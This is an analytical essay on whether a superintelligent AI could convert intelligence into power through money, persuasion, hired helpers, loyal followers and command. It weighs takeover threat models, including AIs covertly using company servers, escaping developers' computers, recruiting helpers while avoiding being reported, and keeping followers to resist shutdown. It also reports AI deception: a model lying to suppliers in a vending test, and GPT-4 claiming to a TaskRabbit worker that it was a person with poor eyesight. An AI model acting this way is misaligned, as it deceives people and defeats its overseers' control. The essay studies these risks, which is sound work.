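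Human history supports Kelly at least as well as it supports Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky answers the question of speed by imagining an observer used to evolution, who insists that nothing important can happen in a year and that the creatures on the savannah will not fly across continents for another ten million years. Humans proved that observer wrong because ideas spread between people much faster than genes spread through a species, and an AI might outpace human learning in the same way. But humans kept testing after they began to think, using faster tests such as trying out a new spear instead of waiting for longer claws to evolve.

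An AI would not have to repeat this history, because it would start with most of what people have written down. But while no animal owned the iron ore, almost every mine, laboratory and bank account today belongs to someone who can refuse to share it. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls this "keyholder" power. A rich person can move money because banks respond to that person's password and signature, and anyone else, however clever, has to find another way in. The essay's author thinks intelligence works in society like privilege escalation, which in computer security means gaining more access to a system than its owner meant to give. The author suspects that a far superior mind could make a sudden leap in power, but is not sure that any individual has made one so drastic since humans first had property and rank.

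Ownership can also help a newcomer who can pay, because owners can sell what they have. Yudkowsky notes that beekeepers, unlike bees, will sell honey for an electronic payment. An AI with money could order steel in an afternoon, although humans took hundreds of thousands of years to learn to make it.

### Two meanings of intelligence

If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, Yudkowsky's reply is true by definition, because anyone who gains money, weapons and followers has shown intelligence. But the reply then doesn't show whether an AI that proves theorems will also get rich. If intelligence means abstract reasoning, the reply is a claim about the world that could be false.

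In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay of 16 May, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes running into this problem when he defined intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel saw that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people plainly do not have the most of it because, as he writes, "the physicists are not running the world."

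A more careful definition of intelligence avoids the difficulty about Stalin. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by how well an agent would do across all computable environments, with more weight given to simpler ones. Stalin's score would depend on how he would do from a vast number of starting points, nearly all of them without a party or a secret police, rather than on what he achieved as head of the Soviet state. This separates ability from resources, and it suggests that a fair test would give different minds the same means and compare how far each one gets.

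Patel thinks that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and it gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel argues that games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning. He also doubts that skill at the valuable tasks AI is trained on, such as coding, is strongly correlated with power. He accepts that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives.

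Some readers of the essay objected that gaining extreme power can depend on intelligence even if the most intelligent people don't gain it. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. In professional basketball, height is a poor guide to which players are best, but almost all of them are much taller than the average man. Likewise, a weak correlation between intelligence and power among powerful people does not show that intelligence is unimportant for becoming powerful.

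Patel's remark about physicists also leaves out people who have turned abstract reasoning into money. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded the investment firm Renaissance Technologies and hired mathematicians and physicists rather than traders. From 1988 to 2018 its main fund, Medallion, earned an average of about 66 per cent a year before fees. Better reasoning let the fund profit from other investors' mistakes, but there were only so many to exploit. The firm has kept the fund to roughly $10 billion because bigger trades would move prices against it.

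He also underrates what coding and mathematics can do on computer networks. The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December could in principle let someone read private data through technical skill alone, without any authority or trust.

### Do a mind's surroundings limit it?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a broader case against equating intelligence with power in his November 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argued that a mind is only one part of a system that includes a body, a culture and tools, so improving the mind alone achieves little. A smart person raised in the jungle, he wrote, "is but a hairless ape". He also argued that if intelligence gave people proportional power, those with exceptional IQs would control their circumstances and solve the great outstanding problems,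 which in his view they do not. He concluded that our surroundings, not our brains, limit our intelligence.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) accepts that every mind needs some experience, but objects that "some" may not be much. Showing that experience is necessary does not show that it takes decades to get. Chollet had asked whether a human brain could survive in an octopus's body, and Yudkowsky asks what difference it would make if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

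He also denies that exceptional people show the limits of intelligence, since Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. The smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no human could reach the Moon. This is a good answer to Chollet's inference from high-IQ people, but it leaves open what a much larger or faster mind would achieve, because nobody has observed one.

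Chollet's claim about high-IQ people is too strong, and Aaronson answered it with the examples of von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. All three changed the world through their ideas, but other people gave or offered them their official positions. President Eisenhower appointed von Neumann to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The government gave Newton his post at the Royal Mint, and he later lost a large sum in the South Sea stock-market crash of 1720. Israel offered Einstein its presidency in 1952, and he declined. Their careers fit Patel's account of power, in which a reputation for brilliance helps because it leads other people to grant authority.

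AlphaGo Zero is Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample. It taught itself Go in three days, and no person could have reinvented the game alone and then beaten its masters, so it refutes the general rule that the best human performance limits what a machine can do. But DeepMind gave it ideal conditions, including an exact model of the game and enough of Google's chips to play nearly five million games against itself. An AI learning to run a country would not have an exact model of the country or be able to make millions of attempts.

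In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. He won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine badly, so one very good mind can beat thousands of ordinary ones. Kasparov was the better player, but he later admitted that he had also followed his opponents' public discussion board during the game, where he could read their plans.

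Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had the same computers for their experiments, AI research might go fifty times faster. Other estimates could be far lower, but even a fivefold speedup in research would contradict Chollet's claim that brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

### Does the more intelligent side win?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that intelligence itself usually obtains money, tools and allies. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the intelligence of all the people who lived between them, and from a society that lets him use what they made.

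According to Grace, someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. She notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. We should therefore not expect an AI that is somewhat smarter than any person to outdo an organisation of that size.

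She adds that money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and that an AI may start with none of them. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful but not dominating advantage. Income is an imperfect measure, though, because many clever people choose work that pays less.

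Grace finds no theoretical reason why greater intelligence should win out over greater resources in the long run. Whether it does depends on how fast each side grows. Suppose David controls *D* dollars and adds a share *d* each year, while the cleverer Charlotte starts with *C* dollars and adds a larger share *c*. She catches up after

*t* = ln(*D*/*C*) / ln((1 + *c*)/(1 + *d*)) years.

If David has $1 trillion growing at 5 per cent a year and Charlotte has $1 million growing at Medallion's 66 per cent, she needs about 30 years to catch up. If she could double her money every month, she would need about 20 months. But after 18 years at Medallion's rate she would reach $10 billion, the size at which the fund stopped growing. Her early growth rate is therefore a poor guide to whether she will catch up. She also needs opportunities that stay profitable at a much larger scale, and she needs David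 not to use his money to stop her.

Chess allows a cleaner comparison between skill and resources. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points, so the weakest would score about one point in every 100,000 games against the strongest. Skill can also make up for missing pieces. For example, a version of the program Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. But skill works by making pieces more effective, so a player still needs some. No program can win with only its king, because a king alone cannot give checkmate.

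### A genius or a population

A developer can run many copies of the same AI model, so a lone genius may be the wrong comparison. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines several hundred million copies, more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. They could earn money, rent more hardware and run more copies. He thinks they might build a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

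Patel also thinks that groups matter more than individuals. His example is Richard Trevithick, a pioneer of the high-pressure steam engine, who died poor although Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. He also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a country's average IQ predicts its success much better than a person's IQ predicts their income. That evidence is weak, because the test data for many countries are poor and wealth raises scores through better schooling and nutrition. Patel's conclusion does not depend on it. He expects automated companies to beat their competitors through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outwit everyone.

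Some readers found this more alarming than the story of the lone genius. One wrote that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer memories. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader of Patel's essay argued that human groups divide skills among their members. A physicist may understand technology but not politics, while a politician may have authority without knowing how technology could help them use it. Each of a thousand copies of one AI could understand both.

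Copies are better at sharing out work than at checking one another's judgement. Suppose every copy's estimate of something has the same typical error, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging *n* copies is then only as accurate as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent advisers, and a million copies are still worth five. A population of copies could answer millions of letters at once, yet all of them might misjudge the same person in the same way. Different instructions or training would reduce this problem, but would also make the copies less alike.

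Grace argues that whether AIs take over the world probably depends on the total amount of AI thinking and how much of it serves the AIs' own aims. All AI systems together probably cannot take over if they are only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably can if they are as capable as a million civilisations. However, the number of AI copies depends on the number of chips, which AIs do not own, so a population of AIs is itself a resource that somebody has to pay for.

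### What people let AI agents use in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei includes internet access in his definition of powerful AI, along with the ability to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. Because the definition assumes this access, it is not evidence that intelligence obtains it. But it is a fair description of what companies are building.

OpenAI unveiled personal agents called Dots in September 2026. They compete with Meta's agent Muse, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up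 Muse accounts in a month and a half.

On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as an agent that finds ways to help before its user asks. It may notice that the price of a television the user bought has dropped by $300, check the shop's policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. It can also help build a website for a user's business and keep looking for customers.

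AI agents still need a person's approval to spend money. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes a digital wallet that gives the agent a payment token in place of the user's card number. The user reviews the items, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, but some retailers have banned AI agents from their sites.

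These products count against part of Grace's argument. She expected people's mistrust of AI to limit its use, but millions of people connected agents to their accounts within months. The products also count against Yudkowsky's reply, because the agents did not get this access by being clever. Companies marketed the access as a convenience, and customers granted it. An agent with little intelligence could receive the same permissions, though people would probably stop using it.

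### AI shopkeepers

Several groups have tested what an AI can earn from a small amount of money. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Because every model starts with the same resources, the simulation comes close to a fair test of ability alone.

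In early 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it ended with less than it started with. On a revised version of the task, the best average rose from about $5,500 in November 2025 to about $8,000 in February 2026, which is evidence that better models earn more from the same start. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so much room remained. Claude Opus 4.6, which held the February record, made some of its money by lying to suppliers and promising refunds that it never paid. In a real market, such tactics would eventually drive away suppliers and customers.

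Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and emailed suppliers, while Andon's staff filled the shelves. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

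Later that year the shop mostly made money, with newer models, better tools and fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI that acted as chief executive helped little. Part of the improvement came from the tools and procedures around the shopkeeper, as Chollet would expect. When Anthropic put a similar machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked the AI into giving its goods away, including a PlayStation 5, and the business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

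All of these tests used models much weaker than the best ones of December 2026, so they show what AI could not do when the tests were run rather than a lasting limit. They also leave out the hardest part of Yudkowsky's claim, beginning with nothing as the first humans did, because somebody gave each AI its starting money, its machine and its permission to trade.

### Resources the AI commands and resources its owner commands

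Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026. Counting this as Claude's wealth would be misleading, because Anthropic decides which models run on its computers and can stop any of them. An AI commands a resource only if it can use the resource for purposes the owner did not choose and the owner cannot easily take it back. The office shop does not meet these conditions, and neither do a Dot's purchases as long as the user approves each one.

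Grace uses the same distinction to argue that AIs may gain power slowly. People earn wages, which they can save and invest in their own plans. An AI usually works without pay, so the profits go to its owner. It may therefore accumulate nothing, even if its work is more valuable than any human's.

In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had asked for money on the social network X. Someone else then created a cryptocurrency that the chatbot promoted, and the currency's total market value reached hundreds of millions of dollars within weeks. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of its wallet. A bank account needs a legal owner, but a cryptocurrency wallet can be used by anyone who has its secret key, so the technology would have allowed an AI to hold that key itself.

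An AI could also gain practical control of resources that still legally belong to its owner. Karnofsky imagines AIs that find security holes in their company's servers and use the machines for their own projects while everything looks normal to the staff. In Grace's milder example, an AI that writes advertisements for its owner slips in material that slightly serves its own goals. Neither requires a wage or a legal right to property, and both become easier when people check less of the AI's work.

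Whether an AI could use its intelligence to obtain money, tools and allies depends on how hard the particular task is. In a discussion of the post *what if superintelligence is just weak*, one reader argued that no amount of intelligence and effort is enough for a task that is "actually implausibly difficult". The reader thought that causing a catastrophe with biology might be such a task, but that scheming, persuading people and escaping from a developer's computers clearly were not. An escaped AI would still need somewhere to run, but it could then keep whatever it earned.

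## Can an AI gain power by persuading and directing people?

An AI can already change people's opinions in conversation and hire them for small jobs. There is much less evidence that it could win lasting loyalty or run an organisation. Persuasion matters because it offers a way around the shortages that sceptics point to. People can do physical work and have money, laboratories and authority, so an AI that could direct enough of them would need neither capital nor a new invention.

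These four kinds of influence have different requirements. To change someone's opinion, an AI needs a few minutes of their attention. To hire someone, it needs money and a task they will accept. A loyal person keeps helping even when they have to give something up or when somebody else offers more. An organisation works only if many people follow orders, including people who disagree or could profit by cheating. Nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions.

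### Conversations that change opinions

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With these details, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with its side by 81 per cent, compared with a human debater who did not have them. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64 per cent of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the details, it had no reliable advantage. On the topics people felt most strongly about, the results were too uncertain to show an advantage.

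This result suggested that AI persuades by using what it knows about each person, but larger experiments give that idea little support. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages an AI had tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of AI persuasion. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The typical conversation moved them 9.4 points further than a control group, and giving the model personal information about them added less than half a point.

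Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from political campaigning, such as appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Conversations were also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

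Fact-checking software, which the team tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the AIs' claims as accurate, but accuracy was lower under the most persuasive settings. The accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use information. The team estimated that an AI with every setting tuned for persuasion would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors do not seem to cause the persuasion, because a model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model gets more of its claims wrong when it produces many of them quickly.

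Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans each exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *Nature* published the study in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement does. Smithsonian Magazine reports shifts of about ten points in similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

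Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, people don't have to finish such a conversation, and voters also hear from the other side.

### AI against expert persuaders

Salvi's debaters were ordinary people recruited online. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much better opponents. They recruited the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, and professional fundraisers who had each held about 10,000 conversations with the public. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues and prepare. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

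| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

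The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a human's length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A length limit may also explain why GPT-4 did not beat people in Salvi's experiment unless it had personal details, since its instructions were to write only a sentence or two at each stage. AIs would not normally face these limits outside an experiment, but their advantage might not carry over to face-to-face conversation, which the team did not test.

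In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI would therefore have to keep talking to people to change their opinions permanently, or else reach them just before a vote.

### From opinions to actions

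An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty and the rest didn't move. The second would be far more useful to an AI looking for helpers, but neither would show that anyone was willing to do something for it.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. The 14,779 British participants talked to an AI and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

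The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Facts worked best for changing opinions but were the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI that needed helpers might therefore do better by looking for people who already agree with it than by trying to convert opponents.

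When participants could put in more effort than signing a petition takes, by clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the cause, the conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average, and even that effect depended on one of the eight petitions. People were easier to persuade when they were given money to donate. In the contest against professional persuaders, Hackenburg's team gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the professional canvassers by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave.

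Chatbots also influence what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61 per cent of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, against about 22 per cent when the product appeared among search results. Warning shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products only lowered the figure to 55.5 per cent. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, the figure fell to 41 per cent. Warnings may work better in politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 British participants, found that an AI persuades people less when they are told that it is trying to.

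Nobody has run an experiment on whether an AI can talk people into crimes or ruinous risks. Investment fraud provides some evidence that messages from strangers can persuade people to take such risks. In 2024, Americans reported losing about $6.6 billion to it, and many of the victims had met the fraudster only online. An AI could run the same schemes on far more people at once. But the victims thought they were making money, so their losses don't show that an AI could persuade people to help overthrow a government.

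### Friction

Adam Elkus argued in "AI Can't Beat Stupid" (*The New Atlantis*, summer 2023) that clever planners fail because they depend on other people. He used the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of "friction", which covers everything that makes a real war harder than a war on paper, such as bad information and broken equipment. Elkus wrote that only the humans meet friction in stories about AI takeover.

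His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, and relied on his secret services to recruit collaborators and report how Ukrainians would react. Informants, spies and officers told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so he expected far less resistance than he met. An AI that worked through people would depend on their reports in the same way. Elkus adds that people are good at cheating machines. Uber and Lyft drivers once coordinated to make the companies' software raise fares, and much of the traffic that online advertisers pay for comes from fake users. The people an AI tried to manipulate would also have their own AI.

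Elkus does not claim to have refuted the stories, and some of his examples show more than others. Putin's officials had reason to fear him, and he had excluded the advisers who might have contradicted him. An AI could ask a thousand people the same question and compare their answers, which would catch individual liars, though not a mistake they all shared. Putin also needed a country of about 40 million people to give in. Elkus's example of the failed effort to get Americans to wear masks during the pandemic also involves a whole population. A takeover plan might need only a handful of helpers, and an AI could approach thousands of people at once and pay those who agreed.

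The more people an AI approaches, however, the more likely it is that someone reports it. Suppose it asks 100 people to help with something plainly criminal. If each has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of telling the police, the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. One report may achieve nothing, because the police receive a great many about suspicious messages. Still, the AI is much safer if the request looks innocent. If each person has only a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 100 will.

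### Hiring

An AI that can pay people to run innocent errands hardly has to persuade them. In 2023, OpenAI reported a test in which GPT-4, with help from researchers, asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight.

RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now offers a marketplace for such work, where AI agents can hire people to inspect a shop, collect a package or attend an event. The site holds the payment until the work is done, which gives some protection against the cheats Elkus expects. It lists more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, but this counts people offering to work, not completed jobs. According to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), the jobs are usually short.

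This makes it quite believable that the stranger in Yudkowsky's story would mix the vials without knowing who sent them. A longer project is harder to disguise, but people have done it. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped enrich uranium, and most of them did not know they were working on a bomb.

The secrecy made the work slower and more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a Los Alamos calculating team solved three problems in nine months without knowing the purpose of the work, and nine problems in three months after he was allowed to tell them. He also found that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in dangerous quantities because nobody had explained the risk. An AI that hid its aims from its workers would lose the benefit of their judgement in the same way. It also would not have the army and the federal government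 behind it, which ran the wartime project.

Relying on paid workers also makes an AI vulnerable. James Fodor pointed out in his 2022 critique of takeover stories that a government can freeze the AI's money, and the workers have no reason to continue once the pay stops. The AI would then need people who were loyal to it.

### Loyalty

Fodor argued that leaders such as Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won followers more through presence, oratory and their accomplishments than through intelligence, and he doubted that an AI could inspire the same conviction through text or video. He also saw no reason to expect a system built to solve problems to have social skills, which people learn over years of dealing with one another.

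In experiments, AI now argues better than champion debaters, which answers the point about skill, at least for text. Nobody had to build these skills in separately, because language models learned from an enormous record of people talking to each other. But moving a stranger's view by 13 points, with an effect that fades within a year, is very different from winning the devotion Napoleon's Old Guard felt for him. Repeated conversation might matter more than any single argument. The experiments tested short conversations between strangers, whereas some people talk to the same chatbot every day for months.

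Some of those people have become deeply attached to chatbots. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine decided that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious, said so publicly and helped it find a lawyer. Google dismissed him. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Two months later OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people.

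In the most alarming case, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and it had encouraged him when he described himself as an assassin. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

These cases show that some people will take serious risks under the influence of a chatbot, even one far less capable than today's. They are weaker evidence that an AI could raise a loyal following for its own purposes. Nothing suggests that any of these systems was trying to recruit anyone. Chail was psychotic, and guards caught him before he reached the Queen, so he was not a reliable agent. We also hear about such people because they are unusual, so it is hard to say how many others would do the same.

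Users who love a chatbot have not been able to protect it either. OpenAI owned the computers, and it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026 despite new protests. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would need followers inside the company, or followers able to run a copy of it elsewhere.

### Giving orders

Patel's view that power depends on authority is most persuasive when applied to commanding an organisation. An AI in command would need people to follow its orders routinely, even when they disagreed, and would have to notice when they disobeyed. Customers persuaded the AI shopkeepers described earlier to give up their stock, and there is no well-documented case of an AI governing a large organisation in its own right.

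An AI could try to gain power through someone who already has authority. Fodor objected that a human front man would have power over the AI, because the followers would be loyal to him. This is a real danger for the AI, but a hidden adviser can have great influence without being the one people obey. After President Woodrow Wilson had a stroke in October 1919, his wife Edith decided for months which papers and visitors reached him. She held no office but influenced the government by controlling what he knew. An AI assistant that reads, sorts and summarises an executive's messages is in a similar position. It would lose its influence if the executive began to suspect it, just as Mrs Wilson depended on her husband's trust.

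Impersonation is a cruder way to direct people. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Human criminals planned the theft, but the case shows that someone who convincingly imitates a boss can get an employee to send a lot of money without earning anyone's loyalty. The deception fails once somebody checks with the real boss, so it suits a single theft much better than running a company.

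### Does persuasion escape Kelly's objection?

Kelly's objection applies to persuasion, because an AI cannot work out by thought alone which words will persuade a particular person. It has to learn from how people react. But experiments on opinions are cheaper and faster than experiments on ageing.

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg's team used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. A second model then wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The conversations lasted nine minutes each, or about 8,400 hours in total, which would cost roughly £100,000 at the £12 an hour the team paid in later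 studies. Thousands of people can talk to an AI at the same time, so the data could be collected quickly.

The best commercial models gained much less from this method, about 0.6 points on average. Their developers had already trained them on people's reactions to their answers, which is a form of the same experiment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it overly flattering, and later said that training on users' ratings may have contributed. A developer with hundreds of millions of weekly users can collect more reactions in a day than the researchers did in their whole study.

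Other kinds of influence are slower to learn. The researchers had to wait months to find out that the effect of a conversation had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and running more conversations in parallel would not have shortened the wait. An AI can learn whether people are loyal only when helping it requires sacrifice, which may take years to happen. It also could not openly practise recruiting people against its owners, because anyone who refused could report it. It could practise on other requests, but the skill might not carry over. In the petition experiments, the methods that worked best on opinions did not work best on actions.

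## Do shortages of resources and experiments delay AI power or cap it?

A shortage of resources limits what an AI can do at any one time, but over several years it usually only delays the AI, because resources can grow and intelligence can help them grow faster. The delay may still determine who ends up with power if rivals use the time well. Its length depends partly on how far better thinking can replace machines, materials and experiments. Economists describe this substitution with a standard formula.

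### A model with two inputs

Let *I* stand for intelligence and *R* for everything else an AI needs, such as laboratories, factories, chips and the experiments they make possible. Output *Y* is

*Y* = [½·*I*^ρ + ½·*R*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. If the price of one input rises by 1 per cent relative to the other, a firm that minimizes its costs cuts its relative use of that input by σ per cent. Enough intelligence can make up for any shortage of resources if σ is at least one, but the scarce input caps output if σ is below one.

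With ρ = −1, σ is ½ and the formula reduces to 2*IR*/(*I* + *R*). An AI with *I* = *R* = 1 has an output of 1. If its resources stay at 1, ten times the intelligence raises output to 1.82, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and no amount raises it above 2. Amdahl's law gives the same figures for a job in which thinking initially takes half the time.

The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches one. The table also covers an AI that is a million times more intelligent than each of its rivals but has only a hundredth of the resources each rival has (*I* = 10⁶, *R* = 0.01). Each rival has *I* = *R* = 1 and so produces 1.

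| Elasticity σ | Ceiling on output when *R* = 1 | Output of the intelligent but poor AI | Resources it needs to match a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1.26 | 0.013 | 0.79 |
| ½ | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 1 | none | 100 | 0.000001 |

At σ = ½ the AI produces a fiftieth of what a rival does, but at σ = 1, where the formula becomes √(*I*·*R*), it produces a hundred times as much as the rival. Nobody has measured σ for intelligence in general, so nobody can be sure whether a superintelligence on a server would be helpless or irresistible.

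All these figures hold *R* fixed. Suppose instead that σ is ½ and resources double every year, so the ceiling doubles every year too. If intelligence merely kept pace with resources, output would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With unlimited intelligence it would be 2, 4, 8, 16, the same series a year early. Growth in resources therefore turns the cap into a delay, and unlimited intelligence puts output one year ahead. At σ = 0.8 it puts output four years ahead.

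### How fast can the other inputs grow?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, thinks an economy is like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, which means that σ is below one for the tasks that make up production. If σ = ½, an unlimited supply of something that accounts for a share *s* of all spending multiplies total output by 1/(1 − *s*). If software accounts for 2 per cent of spending, unlimited software would make a country about 2 per cent richer.

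Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model in which automation speeds up economic growth, but output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would be without the speed-up, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. They based the model on past automation, but AI may take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. By the same formula, if AI could do work that takes 90 per cent of spending, an unlimited supply of that work would multiply output by ten.

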